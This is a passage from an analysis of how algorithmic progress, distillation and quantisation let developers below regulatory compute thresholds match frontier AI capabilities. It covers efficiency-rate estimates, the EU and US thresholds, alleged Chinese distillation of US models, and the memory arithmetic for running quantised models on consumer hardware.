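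*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) illustrates this spread by comparing two models. The final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 30.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, performed as well or better and took 2.8 million hours on less powerful chips. That 11-fold saving is equivalent to more than 300-fold a year, a rate that is unlikely to continue because Meta had probably used more compute than it needed to. If compute fell in proportion to chip-hours, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold for systemic risk, while Llama was well above it.

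Other differences also raise the higher estimates. These estimates include the gains from post-training, the tuning and reasoning practice that follows pre-training, but mostly omit the compute it uses. They include distilled models, which the 6-fold estimate was meant to exclude. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, which improves their scores but shifts some of the compute from training to inference. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data of later models.

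A small developer trying to catch up benefits as much from compute saved by using a stronger model's outputs as from compute saved by a better algorithm, so the broader measure is more relevant here. That is a reason to expect savings of more than 3-fold a year. The evidence for 60-fold is weak, and 6-fold is a reasonable middle figure for training a model without help from a stronger one.

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of r each year, it will have fallen by a factor of k after log(k) ÷ log(r) years.

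| Compute that is then enough | At 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's line for systemic risk | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what the largest Canadian award buys | 40 months | 24 months | 11 months |
| 10²³ FLOP, the EU's line for a general-purpose model | 75 months | 46 months | 20 months |

Someone could train such a model with less compute after these times, but this is not a forecast that anyone will. The times are calculated from the number of operations, the measure used in the laws, so cheaper chips do not shorten them. The cost in money falls faster. With a 6-fold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.4-fold yearly gain from hardware, it falls about 8.4-fold a year, and a tenfold saving takes 13 months instead of 15.

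All three rates describe models released before 2026, and progress at the frontier has since sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each predicts a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This is evidence of a stronger performance effect at one company, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extra compute or how soon anyone else will be able to match the results cheaply.

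### How fast inference gets cheaper

The insurance firm doesn't train models, so the training rates affect it only through the models others train. It benefits directly when a given quality of answer becomes cheaper to produce.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate this decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model on an entire test. This matters because a reasoning model may cost less per token than an older one but use many more. They then estimated how quickly the cost fell among models offering the best combinations of price and score. It fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. They had only 13 such data points for a programming test, and the result is compatible with no decline.

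Prices can fall because models need less computing or because profit margins shrink. To separate the two, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which leave little room for a mark-up because any company can host them. The price of reaching a given science score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware became 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4, and dividing by that leaves about 3-fold for algorithms alone.

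The faster figure, 13-fold a year, comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes Epoch AI's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). Epoch AI tracked how the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has changed since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could correctly answer 75% of a set of graduate-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles.

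The rate of price decline also depends on how new the level of performance is. According to Roodman and Bye, the price falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* reports a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A new capability therefore becomes affordable on modest budgets mostly in its first year or two, and a study that includes many older levels of performance will produce a lower average rate.

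These are prices that companies charge, so they mostly describe use that a provider can see. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) thinks open-weight models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they look. His reason is that frontier models are getting cheaper at any given level of performance as well as better, so customers have less reason to go elsewhere. If that is right, falling prices keep a good deal of ordinary use on monitored servers. The insurance firm might never have bought its workstation if a provider could have read the claim letters for a few dollars a month. The argument is weaker for a firm that must keep its data in the building, and it does not apply to someone who wants to avoid monitoring.

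Meanwhile, the best-performing model at any given time has become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because such models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the apparent progress over time was associated with higher spending on inference. A small user may therefore be able to download a model with a new capability but find it too expensive to use heavily for a while.

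### Improvements that need scale

In Pilz and colleagues' model, an algorithmic improvement helps everyone equally. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate improvements that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute. They measure both by compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new one needs. A gain of 2 means the new method achieves the same result with half the compute.

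The researchers trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one component at a time. A gain of 1 means that a change neither helped nor hurt. A combination of three widely used techniques was supposed to help equally at any size, but its gain fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. Two methods of simplifying attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, hurt the smaller model, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model, both gains were close to 1. This fits the idea that some improvements help only at scale, although neither method had started to help at the sizes tested.

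The largest improvements seem to need scale. From published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Josephson, a co-author, thinks this gives companies with a lot of compute an advantage in research too, because the most valuable ideas can look useless in a small experiment. Tom Davidson, another researcher, disagrees and argues that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments.

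The same MIT group that studied inference prices also tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). When they removed modern components from small models one by one, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other researchers' results for improvements the group had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

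They then compared transformers with an older type of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated a 352-fold advantage for the transformer and a total of about 3,400-fold for all the improvements they considered. By this account, most of that decade's algorithmic progress went to developers who were also increasing their compute. A developer who stayed small would have seen gains not much faster than those from better hardware.

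The larger totals are extrapolations from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the study stops at 2023, before reasoning training. If the result holds, it also weakens the table of times above, which assumes that algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some of the apparent progress over time comes from growing compute budgets. They show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

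This dependence on scale gives less protection than it seems to, because "small" in these experiments means far less compute than "small" in law. The study's figure for 2023 budgets, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, is below even the EU's line for a general-purpose model, yet a developer at that scale would already get most of the 3,400-fold gain. Scale-dependent improvements therefore hold back hobbyists and university groups that train their own models from scratch, but do little to hold back a company that trains at 10²⁴ FLOP, which can use the best methods and stay well under the threshold for systemic risk.

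### Diminishing returns and the "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the returns to extra compute diminish so strongly that models from developers with limited budgets will approach the performance of the best ones. They expect this even if the leading companies increase their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

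The reasoning is easiest to follow with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute C grows:

error = E + k × C^(−α)

E is the error that no amount of training can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the error that compute can reduce. Gundlach and colleagues measured α at about 0.09 in experiments with small transformers, and an earlier study of larger models found 0.15. At those values, ten times as much compute removes between 19% and 30% of the reducible error.

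Even with unlimited compute, a leading developer could only bring the second term, its reducible error, down to zero, so its advantage over a small developer can never be larger than the small developer's reducible error. That error keeps falling as long as the small developer's money buys more effective compute each year. At the combined rate of 8.4-fold a year from algorithms and hardware, the largest possible gap shrinks by 18% to 28% a year, whatever the leader spends.

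The mathematics is sound if the formula holds, but it describes prediction error. It is much less certain that capabilities also converge, since a slight difference in error may decide whether a model can do a task at all. Pilz and colleagues note that being slightly better can be worth a great deal in direct competition, such as trading or litigation. The formula also describes training on a fixed kind of text, while much recent progress has come from reasoning training and tools. So far, progress at the frontier does not appear to be slowing. Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's figures for predicting its own code also show the leader speeding up.

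Convergence is more plausible for particular tasks. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then better methods have mainly helped everyone else catch up. The same could happen with a harmful task if performance on it has a ceiling. The leader would then no longer have a better model for defence, and Pilz and colleagues think the outcome would depend on whether the capability favours attack or defence. The leader might still have more chips, which would let it run more copies of its model.

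### Where the savings go

When something becomes cheaper, people often use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies put all their efficiency savings into training smarter models and stop only when they run out of money.

Spending on AI has risen even as matching an existing model has become cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, according to Pilz and colleagues, and two years later Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures don't prove that efficiency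 caused the growth, since customer demand and investor enthusiasm could have produced much of it anyway. The compute totals also include the cost of serving customers.

Rising budgets change the calculation for the three developers. If a leader's budget grows by a factor g each year while a follower's stays the same, the follower's delay grows by log(g) ÷ log(r) years each year, where r is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If r is 8.4 and the leader's spending grows 3- to 4-fold a year, the delay grows by six to eight months each year. This is an upper estimate because followers raise their budgets too.

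A longer delay gives governments and companies more time to prepare, but in this model the delay grows only because the leader reaches X sooner. The date at which the follower can afford X depends on the follower's budget and on r, and the leader's spending affects neither. In practice, the leader's spending may even bring that date forward. If the best methods show their advantage only at scale, as the MIT and Chicago studies suggest, then it takes a large budget to discover them, and some of them eventually become public.

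The leader's spending also produces a finished model that others may be able to use, so the assumption that developers have only the models they train themselves matters most here. Pilz and colleagues note that a company can sell access to its model or publish the weights, and that the weights can be stolen. A follower who can use the leader's model in one of these ways does not have to wait until training a similar one from scratch becomes affordable.

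## Distillation: copying capability from a stronger model

Distillation is the training of a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Developers routinely distil their own models because smaller ones are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to train its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models, according to Epoch AI. Distillation matters for oversight because developers far below any compute threshold can also use it, and the teacher may belong to a foreign competitor.

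### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and software converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the student learns only which token came next. Training it on the teacher's probabilities as well shows it which other tokens would have been reasonable, so it learns more from each token. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave this method its usual form in 2015, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

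The conversion from logits to probabilities has an adjustable temperature, T. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

Suppose the text so far is "The storm damaged the", and the teacher gives "roof" a logit of 5, "fence" 3 and "piano" 1. If we ignore all other tokens, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 87%, 12% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The higher temperature makes the differences among unlikely words easier to learn. A student could not learn from a single sentence ending in "roof" that storms damage fences more often than pianos.

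Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × H(y, s₁) + λ × T² × KL(t_T ‖ s_T)

Here y is the actual next token, and s and t are the student's and teacher's probabilities at the temperature in the subscript. H is the ordinary training error, which is large when the student gives the correct token a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the text. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal from the second term by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

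This method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token. In practice, this requires access to the teacher's weights, and the two models usually need the same vocabulary. Commercial services typically return only text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A closed model's own developer and anyone with an open-weight teacher can therefore use the method, but an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot.

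### Training on text the teacher wrote

The other form of distillation requires only the teacher's text. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them and filters out bad answers, for example by checking a mathematical result or running code. The developer then trains the student on the remaining answers as on any other text. The two models can have different designs and vocabularies, and the developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights.

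The most useful text from a reasoning model is often its step-by-step working. Several companies hide this working or show only a summary, partly to make copying harder. A developer can also have the student generate many answers, use the teacher to grade them, and apply reinforcement learning to favour those that score well. The student learns from the teacher's judgement without copying its wording.

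### What the FLOP count leaves out

Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: training the teacher, running it to produce outputs, and training the student. Training the student can take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, used 3% of its teacher's training compute and kept 97% of its performance with 40% fewer parameters.

By the rule of thumb, training a student with 32 billion parameters once on 4 billion tokens of teacher text, or about 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 13,000 times higher. On one H100 running at 40% of its top speed and costing US$2 an hour, the training would take about 540 hours and cost roughly US$1,100.

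The rest of the compute is counted elsewhere. The figures below assume that the teacher is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and that the student starts from Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens.

| Work | FLOP | Does it count towards the student's total under EU guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3, the teacher's base | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
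| Generating 4 billion tokens of answers | 3 × 10²⁰ | Yes, unless the text is public |
| The student's earlier training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training the student on the answers | 8 × 10²⁰ | Yes |

The student's total training compute is about a third of the European threshold, and distillation adds only 0.03% to that total. A regulator who saw the full and correct figure could not tell from it that the student got its reasoning ability from a stronger model.

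The last column follows the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers. A developer that trains on synthetic data (text generated by a model) must count the compute used to generate it, including any answers the developer discarded. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Developers do not have to count the compute used to train the teacher. They must estimate their total compute to within 30%, which is difficult if the teacher is a closed model of unknown size.

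Generating training data sometimes takes significant compute. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI. The Biden executive order didn't count this toward a model's training compute, but the EU does.

Under a separate test in the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1,500 times the compute in the example. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this line and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

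A provider with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP appears to keep its duties when it releases a smaller version distilled from it, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission also gives distillation as one reason for defining "model" broadly. An outsider who trains a similar student on the same model's answers does not take on the provider's duties.

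CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, lists distillation among the techniques that could quickly weaken compute thresholds. The Commission can designate a model for its capabilities, but this power is of little help with a distilled model until someone has tested it.

### What students learn and what they miss

DeepSeek provided the best-known demonstration of distillation in January 2025. It fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that its R1 model had worked through. It used no reinforcement learning on these six models. For comparison, it trained a separate copy of one of them, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's examples.

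| Model | 2024 competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The student recovered most of the teacher's mathematical ability, though it lagged further behind in science, which depends more on stored knowledge. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the cheaper way to make a small model reason well, but that advancing the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

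A few weeks later, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* that much less data could be enough. They chose 1,000 questions, collected worked answers from a Google reasoning model and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about seven chip-hours. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it think for longer. Training on their full set of 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave similar results.

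A model is unlikely to learn competition mathematics from 1,000 examples. Qwen had probably learned most of the mathematics during pre-training, and the examples taught it to work at length and check its steps. If so, distillation is cheap partly because someone has already paid to train a strong student model, and a developer without one would not get these results from seven chip-hours of training.

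*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a 2025 study by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, is a more systematic test of when distillation saves compute. The researchers trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's prediction error. They trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities directly, with λ and T both set to 1. When a teacher already existed or could serve many students, distillation beat ordinary training until there was enough data and compute for ordinary training to catch up. Larger students needed more of both to reach that point. If the developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was generally better. A stronger teacher also sometimes produced a worse student, because the gap between them was too large.

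These results favour followers, because the teacher model already exists and someone else has paid for it. But the study measured how well models predict text, not how well they reason or use tools.

Copying can also look more successful than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the students had improved little or not at all on tasks that the training data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy, and using a better base model helped more than training on more ChatGPT answers. Although those students were much weaker than current ones, their results are a reason to discount a student's score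 on any test that resembles its training data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar qualification in a 2026 memo about foreign distillation, reported by ASIS International, writing that the resulting products appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks".

A student may also not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them, but it presents no tests. A 2023 experiment gives the claim some support. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instruction data, including Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The models became more willing to answer harmful requests, although the researchers had not set out to weaken their safeguards. A student can learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a developer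 who collects only useful answers will have few of those.

Some traits pass to a student model without appearing in the text it is trained on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls and had it generate only number sequences. A student trained on those sequences named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A developer copying a competitor's model usually starts from a different base model, so it would be unwise to count on good behaviour passing to the student this way.

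### The dispute over Chinese developers

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. On 12 February 2026, in a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

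In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). It is unclear whether the September figures include the 28 million from June.

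In a joint advisory on 8 September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) said that distillation was the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

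Part of the case against DeepSeek has inconsistent dates. The agencies say it distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies may have meant those versions, but the list does not explain how DeepSeek achieved its original results.

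DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. In exchanges with reviewers before *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI.

A November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built 10,750 training examples from answers by OpenAI's o1 and used them to fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent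 on other people's breakthroughs. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers were using American models' outputs in the same way (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

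There is no agreed estimate of distillation's share. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures do not quantify its role in China's AI sector. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison. Counts of exchanges are a poor substitute because, as the s1 experiment shows, a tiny amount of well-chosen text can make a large difference. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be less than 1% of the text used to pre-train Qwen2.5, but that would not show that their effect was small.

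When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the best evidence that these outputs are valuable, since MiniMax evidently thought the newer ones were worth having. It does not show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chip exports also limits distillation, while Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut those restrictions. Anthropic's argument is weak for fine-tuning alone. Based on the training figures above, training a 32-billion-parameter student on even 151 billion tokens would take only about 20,000 H100-hours, or some US$40,000. The argument is stronger for training the base model and for the reinforcement learning that may follow fine-tuning, which both take far more compute.

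The answer also affects how much public research could be to blame. If distillation explains most of the narrowing, foreign developers are catching up mainly by using products that private American companies built and sold. Published research, including research that governments fund, matters more if better algorithms and engineering explain more of the narrowing.

### What a subsidy would change

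Fine-tuning a student model is already so cheap that a subsidy would rarely decide whether it happens. At US$2 an hour, the s1 training run would cost about US$14. Canada's fund only accepts projects with at least C$100,000 in compute costs, about 65 times the cost of the larger example.

Generating the training text can cost much more than training the student on it. At an assumed price of US$10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost US$40,000, nearly forty times the cost of training. A hundred billion tokens would cost US$1 million. A developer with time on a public computer could avoid most of that cost by running an open-weight teacher there. If the developer then published the dataset, others could use it for free, and under the EU guidelines nobody would have to count the compute used to generate it.

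Public compute could also support reinforcement learning after distillation, which takes little compute for small models. In February 2025, a team based at the University of California, Berkeley, further trained DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using about 3,800 A100-hours. This raised the model's score on the mathematics competition from 29% to 43% and, by the team's estimate, cost US$4,500. Training a large model costs far more. R1-Zero's reasoning training, at a fifth of its base model's compute, comes to roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same assumed speed and price, that would take 480,000 H100-hours and cost nearly US$1 million. A start-up might struggle to pay for this itself, but one of Canada's larger awards would cover it.

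Governments can also encourage distillation without paying for compute. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed promote it as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models. A factory that runs a distilled model on its own machines becomes an unmonitored user, like the insurance firm.

Metered access would not necessarily reveal where a student model's abilities came from. Unless the grant requires recipients to declare their training data, the operator can't tell whether a model spent 540 hours learning from another company's model or from the recipient's own documents.

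## Quantisation: running capable models on ordinary hardware

At the precision developers normally use, the 32-billion-parameter student model in the distillation example needs 64 GB of memory, twice what a top gaming card has. Quantisation shrinks the model to about 16 GB by storing each number with fewer bits. The usual methods need little or no further training, so they add almost nothing to a FLOP count, and anyone who has the weights can use them. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) notes that the chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command.

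### Rounding weights to a few levels

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, set out a standard way of getting from one to the other. The software finds the largest weight in a group, ignoring minus signs, and uses it to set a scale factor, s. It then divides every weight by s and rounds to the nearest whole number:

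s = largest weight ÷ (2^(N−1) − 1)

stored number = round(weight ÷ s)

restored weight = s × stored number

N is the number of bits. At 4 bits the divisor in the first line is 7, so the stored numbers run from −7 to 7. If a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the scale factor is 0.1. The software stores 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the model calculates with 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. At 2 bits the divisor is 1 and the scale factor is 0.7, so the model calculates with 0.7, 0, 0 and 0.

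One unusually large weight can cause similar errors at 4 bits. If the group also contained a weight of 7, the scale factor would be 1, and the original four weights would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The software therefore splits the weights into small groups, typically of 32 to 128, and gives each group its own scale factor. Storing the scale factors takes space, which is why Kaya's standard 4-bit files use 4.5 bits per weight. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding so that it changes the model's calculations less.

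All of this happens after training. In quantisation-aware training, the developer instead simulates the rounding during training, so the weights adjust to it. This takes more compute but works much better at very low precision. Some developers also publish models that are already quantised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, stores most of its weights in a 4-bit format, and its 21 billion parameters take up about 14 GB.

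### What fits on which machine

The memory a model's weights need follows from a simple rule:

bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 16 GB at 4 bits, or about 17 GB with the scale factors. It also needs working memory, mostly for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token the model has read or written. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. The total of about 26 GB fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB. By the same calculation, the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters.

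Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer. Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then take about 16 GB, bringing the total for the 32-billion-parameter model to 35 GB, too much for the card. A determined user may get around this with techniques that shrink the cache, but a model whose weights fit on the card may still run out of memory on a long task.

The strongest open-weight models are far too big for ordinary hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts their weights at around 1 TB. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the largest open-weight model listed in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), has 2.4 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would need 1.2 TB, or 38 gaming cards, not counting working memory.

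Qwen3.8 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Only 95 billion of its parameters are active at a time, so producing a token takes about 4% of the computation that an ordinary model of the same size would need. But the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

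The same is true of much smaller models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, a ninth as many as Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. But at 16 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up slightly more memory, 61 GB against 56 GB, according to the model list in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026).

A user can also keep part of a model in the computer's main memory and fetch it as needed. Yang and Armour tried this with models of 122 billion and 397 billion parameters on a single data-centre chip. The answers were about as good, but the work took 7 to 19 times as long as they estimated it would with everything in the chip's own memory. An ordinary PC moves data between the two kinds of memory more slowly than that chip does, but the test handled many requests at once, and a single user would need fewer of the model's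 experts at a time. A patient user could probably tolerate the delay for a few questions a day.

### What the rounding costs

Quantising a model to 8 bits barely reduces its quality. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit configurations on seven tests. The 8-bit versions scored a median of 0.15 points lower and used about a quarter less energy.

At 4 bits, the result depends on the model's size and the quantisation method. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested several methods of quantising models after training. The ranges below run from the worst method's average score to the best method's, across six tests of mathematics, science, programming and other reasoning.

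| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 61.2–73.2 | 45.7–67.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.8 | 74.1–77.3 | 64.4–74.7 |

The score of 61.2 comes from plain rounding, and every better method kept the small model above 70 at 4 bits. The researchers used no more than 100 questions per test, so differences of a point or two, including the apparent gains, mean little.

Quantised models also tend to reason for longer. With two of the 3-bit methods, the small model wrote nearly four times as many reasoning tokens as the original. At 4 bits the increase was usually modest, but it could still cancel the time saved by producing each token faster. On one test, the 4-bit version of the small model took 292 seconds and the original took 285.

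Below 3 bits, small models degrade badly. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found mild damage to a 32-billion-parameter model at 2 bits but much more to an 8-billion-parameter one, which more often got stuck in loops or ran out of tokens before answering. According to *ThinkBit* (2026), reducing a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 1 bit shrank it from 3.44 GB to 0.25 GB, but its score fell from 55.5 to 41.7 on a general-knowledge test and from 41.4 to 0.7 on competition mathematics.

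Training can recover some of this loss. *Right On Q* (2026) trained 2-bit models on reasoning that the models had generated themselves. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than 2-bit models twice its size produced by any of the other methods. If such methods spread, the 40-billion-parameter ceiling for a gaming card will rise.

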